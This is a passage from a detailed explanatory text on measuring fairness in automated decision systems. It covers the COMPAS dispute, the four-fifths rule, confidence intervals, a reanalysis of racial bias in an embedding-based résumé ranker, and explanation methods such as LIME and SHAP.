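Subtracting one from the other gives 0.2(*m*₁ − *m*₀) = 0.2, so the two averages differ by 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified one 0. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of recruiters would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof applies to human decision-makers too.

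Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses the relationship between the two in both directions. When error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR). In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, the difference between 50% and 38%. The gap closes only if base rates are equal or the screener accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

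Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair. The theorem covers criteria that compare the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a system can meet every criterion on the list and still fail another one. Because the theorem counts every difference in the data as a possible violation, including ones that nobody would object to, it is a better argument against fairness certificates than against measuring fairness.

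### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues accused the tool of bias against Black people.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

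| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and argues that the tool has predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defend it as well calibrated. Among people rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. By this standard, COMPAS treated the two groups roughly alike and, if anything, slightly underestimated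 the risk for Black defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely to be wrongly labelled, and Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at a cut-off of 7. Another objection was that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scores before trial, so people awaiting trial are the right population for assessing that deployment, and the objection applies better to the county's use of the scores than to ProPublica's test.

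Both sides' figures were broadly correct. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates. Equalising the false positive rates while holding precision at the white defendants' level would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. She suggested that giving up equal precision may be preferable in some cases, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. In US employment, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex.

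The error gap can cause harm even though it has an arithmetical explanation. If a higher-risk label adds a year to a sentence, the gap of 21 percentage points in false positive rates means that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. Chouldechova also found that the gap persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false high-risk label were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times without the adjustment.

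### How close a system can get

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organisations demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small gaps between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision. They found many combinations of rates that stay within these limits even when base rates differ moderately, and confirmed this in experiments on five real datasets. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets that also suggest the trade-offs are smaller in practice than the theorems imply.

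In the example, a tolerance of five percentage points is enough if the screener improves. Suppose it accepts 75% of qualified applicants from A and 80% from B, with false positive rates of 13.2% and 8.6%. Precision is then 85% for A and 80% for B, so all three gaps are within five points. This is arithmetically possible, but the screener would have to judge B much more accurately than the original screener does. The disparate impact ratio would be only 0.68.

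Bell and colleagues found that near-fairness is easier to reach when places are scarce. This may be partly because scarcity shrinks the gaps between groups. If the firm had 24 places and gave them all to qualified applicants from A, the true positive rates would be 4.8% for A and 0% for B. The difference is within a five-point tolerance, even though B gets no places. When places are scarce, the ratio of the two rates is more informative than the difference.

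Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the allowed gaps between groups get very small, either the system must predict almost perfectly or the groups must have nearly equal base rates. Bell's findings are compatible with this because the gap they allow, five points, is not very small. How much room a system has to stay within the allowed gaps depends on the base rates, the system's accuracy and the size of those gaps. An assessor can work this out before anyone builds a model.

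### Choosing a metric for the context

Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter for people working on public policy, advises starting from social and policy goals and then finding the statistical property that matches them. It helps to identify first whom each kind of error harms. When a high score leads to a penalty, such as detention or a fraud investigation, a false positive harms the person directly, so the false positive rate deserves most attention. When a high score brings help, the false negative rate matters more. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils who are likely to fail. A struggling pupil whom the model misses loses the help, while a pupil who gets unnecessary tutoring loses little. In hiring, false negatives harm qualified applicants, while false positives mostly harm the employer.

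An error may also harm someone other than the person being assessed. If a court releases a person who then commits a violent crime, the false negative harms the victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that false negatives in criminal justice cost between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as false positives. These estimates can justify a lower cut-off for everyone, but they don't show how errors should be distributed across groups.

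Calibration matters most when people use the score as advice. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if a score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently based on their group. The COMPAS high-risk label meant different things for women and men. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who relied on the label alone would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

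True positive rates, false positive rates, precision and calibration all depend on the recorded outcome, which may be unreliable. In the COMPAS data the outcome was arrest, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, all of these metrics can be misleading.

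For example, suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 people and 500 reoffenders. Police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in North and 200 in South. A tool that identified every reoffender correctly would have a recorded false positive rate of 17% in North and 38% in South, so it would seem biased against South. A tool that predicted the arrests perfectly would pass every test but flag twice as many people in North. Obermeyer's hospital study found a similar fault in using spending as a measure of illness. Demographic parity has an advantage when recorded outcomes are this doubtful, because it doesn't use them, but it also ignores real differences in need or qualifications.

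Evaluators who choose a main metric should still report the others. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single metric can obscure the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. Someone who knew only that the screener had equal error rates would miss its ratio of 0.76, the figure an American employment lawyer would probably ask for.

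### The four-fifths rule

That lawyer would compare the ratio with 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several US agencies adopted in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcer of laws against job discrimination. A low ratio does not settle a case. Traditionally, an employer could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business purpose, and the person suing then had to point to a less discriminatory alternative.

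Fairness researchers have applied the threshold well outside hiring, but it is a rule of thumb. Wilson and colleagues note that there is no empirical evidence that 0.8 marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. The ratio also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. If a system approves 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the system passes, although the second group's rejection rate is ten times the first's. A firm can also pass without helping anyone, because the example screener would reach 0.80 either by accepting 20 more people from B or by rejecting 25 more from A.

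The rule's official status is now in doubt. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines in June. The department argues that disparate impact law should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On 31 July, the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules, according to the law firm NT Lakis, which expects little practical effect on private employers.

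In July, National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that such plans do not change existing law by themselves. The bigger change may come from the Supreme Court. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate impact liability is on its way there. American employers may therefore have less legal reason to calculate the ratio.

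### Missing protected attributes

To compute group metrics, an assessor must know who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not record this. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the mandatory reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. One commissioner defended collecting the data because it helps to detect disparate impact. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the 2–1 vote only opened the proposal to comment, so employers must still report for now. The reports cover workers, not applicants, but a firm that no longer has to file them may be less likely to record race and sex.

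Even recorded attributes may be someone else's judgement. ProPublica relied on the race that the sheriff's office had entered for each defendant.

When group membership isn't recorded, assessors often guess it from surnames, first names or postcodes, and the errors distort the result. Suppose an assessor of the example screener mislabels a random 20% of each group as the other. The people labelled A then consist of 800 from A and 200 from B, and their selection rate is 47.6%. The rate for those labelled B is 40.4%. The disparate impact ratio becomes 0.85 instead of 0.76, so the system appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

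If the assessor knows the error rate, perhaps because some applicants have stated their ethnicity, they can correct the measured rates. The true rates *a* and *b* satisfy 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 47.6% and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 40.4%, which gives 50% and 38% again. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the decisions, but errors in guessing ethnicity from names may well be related to them. Suppose the guesses are right for everyone in A but put 200 people from B into A, because their names are typical of A. If the screener also favours such names and accepts half of those 200, it accepts 280 of the remaining 800. The measured ratio is then 0.70, so the error exaggerates the gap.

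### Intersecting groups

A system can treat men and women equally, and older and younger people equally, while treating older women badly. Suppose four groups of 100 people each apply for a loan, and the lender approves 60 older men, 20 younger men, 20 older women and 60 younger women. The approval rate is 40% for men, for women, for older people and for younger people. The ratio of approval rates is therefore 1.0 between the sexes and between the age groups, yet older women are a third as likely to get a loan as older men. Smola and Smola cite earlier work showing that audits of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others.

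The COMPAS dispute concentrated on Black and white defendants and left out other groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else in the same dataset and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average only 25 per combination, too few for reliable rates. Assessors therefore have to choose which combinations to examine. Complaints and interviews with affected people are a sensible guide, since they can reveal groups that nobody thought to list.

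### Outcomes recorded only for the people selected

Firms rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and lenders rarely find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid. The example firm would know that 400 of its 500 recruits from A and 240 of its 380 from B were qualified. It could calculate precision but not the true or false positive rate, because it would not know how many of the people it rejected were qualified.

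This can mislead the firm. The screener already selects qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate, but with only the precision figures of 80% and 63%, the firm might conclude that it holds applicants from B to a lower standard and raise their cut-off. That would turn away more qualified people from B. Without further data, the firm can only put limits on the true positive rate for B, which would be 100% if none of the 620 rejected applicants from B were qualified and 28% if all of them were.

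One solution is to accept a few rejected people at random. If the firm took on 50 of the 620 and found five of them qualified, it would estimate that it had missed 62 qualified applicants, for a true positive rate of about 79%. This is close to the real 80%, although a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. A lender can accept the resulting losses as the cost of the information, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants to get a better estimate, and people in custody have little chance to reoffend. ProPublica left time in custody out of part of its analysis, but this does not show what those people would have done if free.

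Another solution is to collect evidence independently of the firm's own decisions. In an audit study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a protected attribute. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to make the groups equal on the usual measures. But data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

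## From a measured difference to an estimate of risk

A disparate impact ratio of 0.76 describes how unequal one set of selections was. It doesn't show how often the system produces results that unequal, how much of the gap is due to chance, or how many people are disadvantaged. A fairness metric usually measures only the size of a harm, but estimating risk also requires its probability.

### Severity without likelihood

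Wilson and colleagues take this criticism from risk science, a field that emerged in the 1980s from the study of hazards such as nuclear accidents and smoking. Its practitioners describe a risk by the severity of the possible consequences and the uncertainty about them.

The share of vacancies in which a hiring tool's ratio falls below 0.8 depends on both the ratio's average and how much it varies. If the ratio follows a bell curve across vacancies with an average of 0.85, about 16% of vacancies fall below 0.8 when the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 31% do when it is 0.10. If the average is 0.75, the same increase in standard deviation lowers the share from about 84% to 69%.

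Wilson and colleagues checked 21 metrics that researchers use to evaluate hiring tools. They counted a metric as a measure of likelihood only if it met the mathematical definition of a probability. Only sAUC, the test for proxies, met that definition, and even sAUC does not give the chance of unfair treatment. But an assessor can get a likelihood from almost any severity metric by calculating it for many vacancies and counting the bad results, so the failure of the other 20 metrics is less serious than it sounds.

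They also found, more worryingly, that 21 of 28 reported results using these metrics had no estimate of variability, so readers could not tell whether a gap was stable or due to chance.

### How sample size limits a result

Suppose a firm selects 20 of 50 applicants from one group and 16 of 50 from another. The selection rates are 40% and 32%, and the ratio is 0.8. Two more selections from the second group would have made it 0.9. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, is:

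interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √((1 − *s*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *s*₂)/*x*₂)

Here *x* is the number selected from each group and *s* is the selection rate. For the firm, SE is √(0.60/20 + 0.68/16), or about 0.27. The table shows what happens when the rates stay the same and the groups grow.

| Applicants per group | Selected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 and 16 | 0.8 | 0.47 to 1.36 |
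| 500 | 200 and 160 | 0.8 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 and 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 50 applicants per group, the true ratio could be below 0.5, or the second group could be the favoured one. With 500, there is good evidence of a gap, but not of whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. The screener in the previous section has a ratio of 0.76 with 1,000 applicants per group. Its interval is 0.69 to 0.84, so a lawyer could not be confident that the true ratio is below 0.8.

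*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes an argument for calling a model fair if the confidence interval for each sensitive attribute's effect includes zero. An unfair model can pass this test when the sample is small. The interval for the firm with 50 applicants per group includes perfect equality, but only because the sample is too small to rule out much.

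Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 50,000 applicants per group, the difference between selection rates of 40% and 39% is statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.975 and few people would call the gap serious. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reports that American courts nevertheless give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. An assessor needs the significance test to judge the strength of the evidence and the ratio to judge the size of the gap.

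### The 2024 résumé experiment

Wilson and colleagues demonstrate their approach on data from an earlier experiment, reported in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of each résumé, all with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

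The researchers tested three *embedding models*, language models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored each résumé by how similar its list was to the job description's, and treated the highest-scoring 10% as selected. For each model and occupation, they then tested whether some groups were selected more often than others.

White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and white men's names were ahead of Black men's in all 27 tests comparing the two. Wilson and colleagues interpret the 85.1% as the chance that white candidates would outrank equally qualified Black candidates. This goes too far, because each test pooled all the job descriptions in an occupation. The figure is the share of model and occupation combinations that favored white names, and the result for a single vacancy could easily go the other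 way.

The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, which roughly matches the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan chose equally frequent names instead, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. So the models may have been responding partly to rarity. A real applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, but the cause, and the likely result with other names, are much less certain.

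### Reanalysing GritLM

The 2026 reanalysis focuses on one of the three models, GritLM, and compares white men with Black men. For each ranking, Wilson and colleagues calculated the disparate impact ratio among the top 50 candidates. The ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 1, an even split, to 0.042, a split of 2 to 48.

They estimated chance variation with the *bootstrap*, which uses the observed data as a stand-in for the wider population. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the observed ratios, putting each one back after drawing it, so some ratios appear several times and others not at all. It then records the sample's average. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages ran from 0.759 to 0.768.

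This narrow interval describes the average ratio over thousands of rankings. An employer with a single vacancy would see only one ranking, and its ratio could be anywhere from 0.042 to 1. To estimate likelihood, Wilson and colleagues counted a ranking as harmful if its ratio was below 0.8. By that definition, harm occurred in 55.4% of rankings, with a bootstrap interval of 54.1% to 56.7%.

These intervals are probably too narrow. Their width suggests they were calculated from about 5,700 rankings, the product of 571 job descriptions and the original study's ten wordings of the instruction. But the ten rankings for each job are hardly independent. If the wording made no difference, there would effectively be only 571 results, and the interval for harm would widen to roughly 51% to 60%. The same 40 names also appear in every ranking, which makes the rankings less independent still.

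A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for the repeated jobs by resampling whole jobs instead of single rankings. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used one in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* because their data included four pairs of résumés for each job advertisement, but it didn't change any important conclusion. Resampling of any kind is unreliable for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that many resamples then contain no selected members of a group, which makes the intervals off-centre and too narrow.

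A more basic difficulty is that 55.4% has to be compared with a baseline. If someone drew 50 names at random from a large pool, half white men and half Black men, the ratio of the smaller group to the larger would average about 0.81, by binomial arithmetic. It would fall below 0.8 in 48% of draws, because a split of 22 to 28 is enough.

| Threshold | Most even split below it | GritLM's rankings below it | Random draws below it |
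|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 to 28 | 55.4% | 48% |
| 0.666 | 19 to 31 | 20.7% | 12% |

GritLM does worse than the lottery at both thresholds, but much of what the reanalysis counts as harm could occur without any bias, because dividing the lower rate by the higher one turns every chance difference, in either direction, into a shortfall. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research showing that sampling variability can inflate summaries of disparity in general.

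The lottery is only a rough comparison. The pool held 40 versions of each résumé, one per name. A model that mostly ignored names would rank those versions close together, so it would split the places more evenly than a lottery would. A better baseline would come from shuffling the group labels among the 40 names many times and recalculating the ratio each time. Reporting which group got fewer places would also help, since the ratio is the same for 22 Black men and 28 white men as for the reverse.

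### The threshold of 0.666

Wilson and colleagues distinguish *stochastic uncertainty*, which is chance variation between cases, from *epistemic uncertainty*, which is a lack of knowledge that more research can reduce. For instance, nobody knows which ratio best marks the start of unfairness, so the researchers repeated the count with a threshold of 0.666. They then found harm in 20.7% of rankings instead of 55.4%.

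They derived the lower threshold from a chi-square test, a standard check of whether counts differ by more than chance would explain. A split of 20 to 30, they state, is the smallest significant disparity with 50 candidates from two groups, and 20/30 is 0.666. That is correct if each group has 50 candidates, of whom 20 and 30 succeed. But the reanalysis selected 50 candidates in total. An even split would be 25 to 25, so the test statistic is:

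χ² = (20 − 25)²/25 + (30 − 25)²/25 = 2.0

The statistic must reach 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The most even split that reaches this threshold is 18 to 32, with a χ² of 3.92 and a ratio of 0.5625. The correction would change little, since it mainly reclassifies the rankings that split 19 to 31, but the 20.7% would fall somewhat.

Using significance as a threshold for harm is the bigger mistake. If the employer selected 500 people instead of 50, a split of 228 to 272, which is a ratio of 0.84, would be significant. A ratio above 0.8 would then count as harmful simply because there was more data, even though the applicants were treated no worse.

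Wilson and colleagues combine the two counts into a single range for the chance of harm, from 19.67% (the bottom of the bootstrap interval at 0.666) to 56.70% (the top of the interval at 0.8). They intend the range to express the assessor's belief that harm is somewhere between slightly less likely than two heads in two coin tosses and slightly more likely than one head in one toss. However, the two ends refer to different events, so someone who has settled on 0.8 as the definition of harm has no reason to believe that its chance might be 20%.

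The range also accounts only for uncertainty about the threshold. It leaves out the effects of name frequency, which reversed the overall racial result in the original study, and of model choice. Gao and colleagues gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically white or Black name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

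These models answered yes or no, whereas GritLM compared texts, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But an employer using a 2026 chat model could not infer even the direction of its model's bias from the GritLM result. Gao and colleagues also make the likelihood easier to see by reporting how often the name changed the decision. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this happened in 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favour of the white name and 443 times in favour of the Black one.

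### The AI Risk Report Card

Wilson and colleagues propose a one-page *AI Risk Report Card* to explain such results to people outside research. It has six parts: the activity, the consequence, its severity, the stochastic uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty and an overall level of risk. In their example, they give GritLM an overall rating of "very high risk", with moderate severity and minimal variability. They rate the epistemic uncertainty as high because the experiment simplifies hiring and experts disagree about what counts as harm.

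Separating the kinds of uncertainty is useful because a manager who sees that the main problem is lack of knowledge has a reason to commission a local test before buying or rejecting the tool. The example card is less convincing because "minimal variability" applies to the average, and a recruiter could easily take it to mean that the tool behaves consistently from one vacancy to the next.

The overall rating also seems to conflict with the criteria in the paper's appendix, which reserve "very high" for potentially extreme consequences and give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. The reason stated on the card for the higher rating is "moderate harm and high uncertainty", though one could also defend it by pointing to the split of 2 against 48. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card helps its readers.

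### Exposure, human reviewers and scale

Nobody lost a job in the résumé experiment. Estimating the risk of a deployed system from those results requires knowing at least how many people go through the system, what recruiters do with the rankings, and whether the same people lose out repeatedly.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), shows how much difference exposure makes. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them between 2018 and 2022, scoring applicants on how they played online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which would not cause concern.

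The researchers then examined each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they applied a correction, which cut the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. But these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986). If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward.

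That is much closer to an estimate of risk than a ratio is, because it counts real applications in a known setting. But most applicants did not report their race, and the researchers had no record of whom the employers hired. They treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

The harm was also unevenly spread among individuals. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software did not recommend 4% for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The simplest formula for expected harm multiplies the number of decisions by the average harm of each, so it would count ten rejections for one person the same as one rejection each for ten people, though the first may well do more damage.

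Even where recruiters read applications, they may not correct a biased ranking. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose between applicants, some with the help of biased AI recommendations. The University of Washington's summary, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that participants showed little bias on their own but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. This was a laboratory task with AI-written résumés, so the rate at a particular firm could be higher or lower. Still, the result suggests that an assessor should not assume that human review removes most of the risk.

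### The case for and against a number

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, argue for measuring risks despite these gaps, rather than only describing them in words. Organisations often deploy models they bought or inherited, without records of how the models were built. An assessor who can at least submit inputs and see the outputs can still test such a model, much as a home inspector checks a house without having watched its construction. Standard measurements also let buyers compare products, and regulators can enforce a numerical limit more easily than a promise to be careful.

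Piorkowski and colleagues say that a risk metric should be reliable and valid, and that a difference between two models' values should indicate a meaningful difference in risk. A ratio based on 50 selections often does not meet the last requirement. For example, two rankings with ratios of 0.72 and 0.85 may differ only by chance.

They acknowledge that every measurement discards information, as a credit score does about the person behind it. There are more than 70 fairness metrics to choose from, and the right threshold depends on the use. Combining several metrics into one score discards even more information, and people tend to drop the caveats when they pass the score on. They compare this to news reports of opinion polls, which announce that a candidate is ahead although the lead is within the margin of error.

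Standard scores, like standard constructs, conflict with local needs. Fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, so that model's total score cannot be compared with a hiring tool's. The dimensions that Piorkowski and colleagues list, such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, can also be measured from the model and its data alone, so a score built from them would describe the pymetrics software but not the 39,986 applications.

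These objections are strongest against a single overall score. A number is easier to defend when it informs a specific decision and is reported with its uncertainty. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that uses the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen limit, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group to recommend fixing the system, collecting more data, monitoring the system or doing nothing for now. The firm that selected 16 and 20 people would probably do best to collect more data, since its sample is tiny and its true ratio is about as likely to be below 0.8 as above it.

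In simulations, Fan and Wang's rule reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. Calculating that average required assigning a loss to each kind of mistake. A real employer would have to decide how many unnecessary repairs are worth making to avoid leaving one unfair system in place, and applicants may well disagree with the employer's answer.

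## How explanation methods work and how far they can be trusted

An employer who decides to fix a fairness gap can use explanation methods to look for its cause. Most of these methods are *post hoc*, meaning people apply them to a finished model, and *local*, meaning they explain one output at a time. Many produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each input, or *feature*, a share of the credit for that output. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model computes.

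The choice of method depends partly on the assessor's access to the model. An assessor with *query access* can only submit inputs and see outputs. An assessor with *internal access* can read or change the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes).

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
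|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One case and many altered copies of it | Weights for a few features | Queries |
| SHAP | One case and a baseline to compare it with | A share of the score for every feature | Queries, in its general form |
| Integrated gradients | One case and a baseline | A share of the score for every feature | Gradients |
| Counterfactual explanation | One case and the outcome the person wants | A small change that would produce that outcome | Queries |
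| Global surrogate | Many cases and the model's outputs for them | A simple model that imitates the original | Queries or past outputs |
| Interpretable model | Training data | A model that people can read | The model itself |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple formula, much as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. To explain a résumé's score, LIME deletes words at random to make perhaps 5,000 altered copies, then submits each copy to the ranker. It gives each copy a weight that depends on its distance *D* from the original:

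weight = e^(−*D*²/*σ*²)

A copy at distance *σ* gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02. LIME then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the closest copies the most weight and using at most a set number of words. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, so a coefficient of 6 for "manager" means that the word adds about six points to the scores of résumés very similar to this one.

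Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection that would not help it classify messages from elsewhere, and its accuracy score did not show this.

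An analyst using LIME chooses what counts as a feature and how large the neighbourhood is, and both choices affect the result. For images, the features are usually patches of the picture, and no combination of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, a linear formula won't fit. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure this fit on the altered copies, so an assessor can report it with the explanation.

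### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. Suppose a ranker gives a score of 40 to an applicant with neither relevant experience nor a favoured postcode. Experience alone raises the score to 60, the postcode alone raises it to 50, and both together raise it to 80. Ten of the 40 extra points appear only when both features are present, so it isn't obvious how to divide them between the two features. The Shapley method adds the features in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

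| Order | Experience adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, then postcode | 60 − 40 = 20 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Postcode, then experience | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The two averages sum to the rise of 40. For *M* features, the general formula is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is any set of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are known. The factorials count the orders in which the features in *S* come before feature *i*. With two features, every weight is one half.

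Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that it gives the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares plus a starting value equal the model's output; a missing feature gets a share of zero; and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so their Kernel SHAP method tests a sample of them and estimates the shares by weighted linear regression. This is close to the LIME procedure but uses different weights.

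### Baselines and correlated features

Most models cannot score an application that has no postcode, so SHAP has to substitute a value. The shares of 25 and 15 come from comparing the applicant with someone who has neither feature. Other comparisons give different shares for the same applicant and model.

| Compared with | Starting score | Experience | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither feature | 40 | 25 | 15 |
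| Someone with experience only | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A pool where half have each feature, independently | 57.5 | 13.75 | 8.75 |
| A pool where half have both and half have neither, gaps filled at random | 60 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| The same pool, gaps filled from people who match on the known feature | 60 | 10 | 10 |

All five answers are arithmetically correct. Experience accounts for most of the score when the applicant is compared with one who has nothing, and for none of it when the applicant is compared with one who is equally experienced.

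When experience and postcode are correlated, the method of filling in missing values also matters. *Interventional* SHAP draws the missing value at random from the whole pool. This creates combinations of experience and postcode that don't exist in the pool, and the model may behave oddly on such unfamiliar cases. *Conditional* SHAP draws only from people who match the applicant on the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the two versions give the same values only if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form but offered the shortcut of assuming independence, which makes the calculation interventional.

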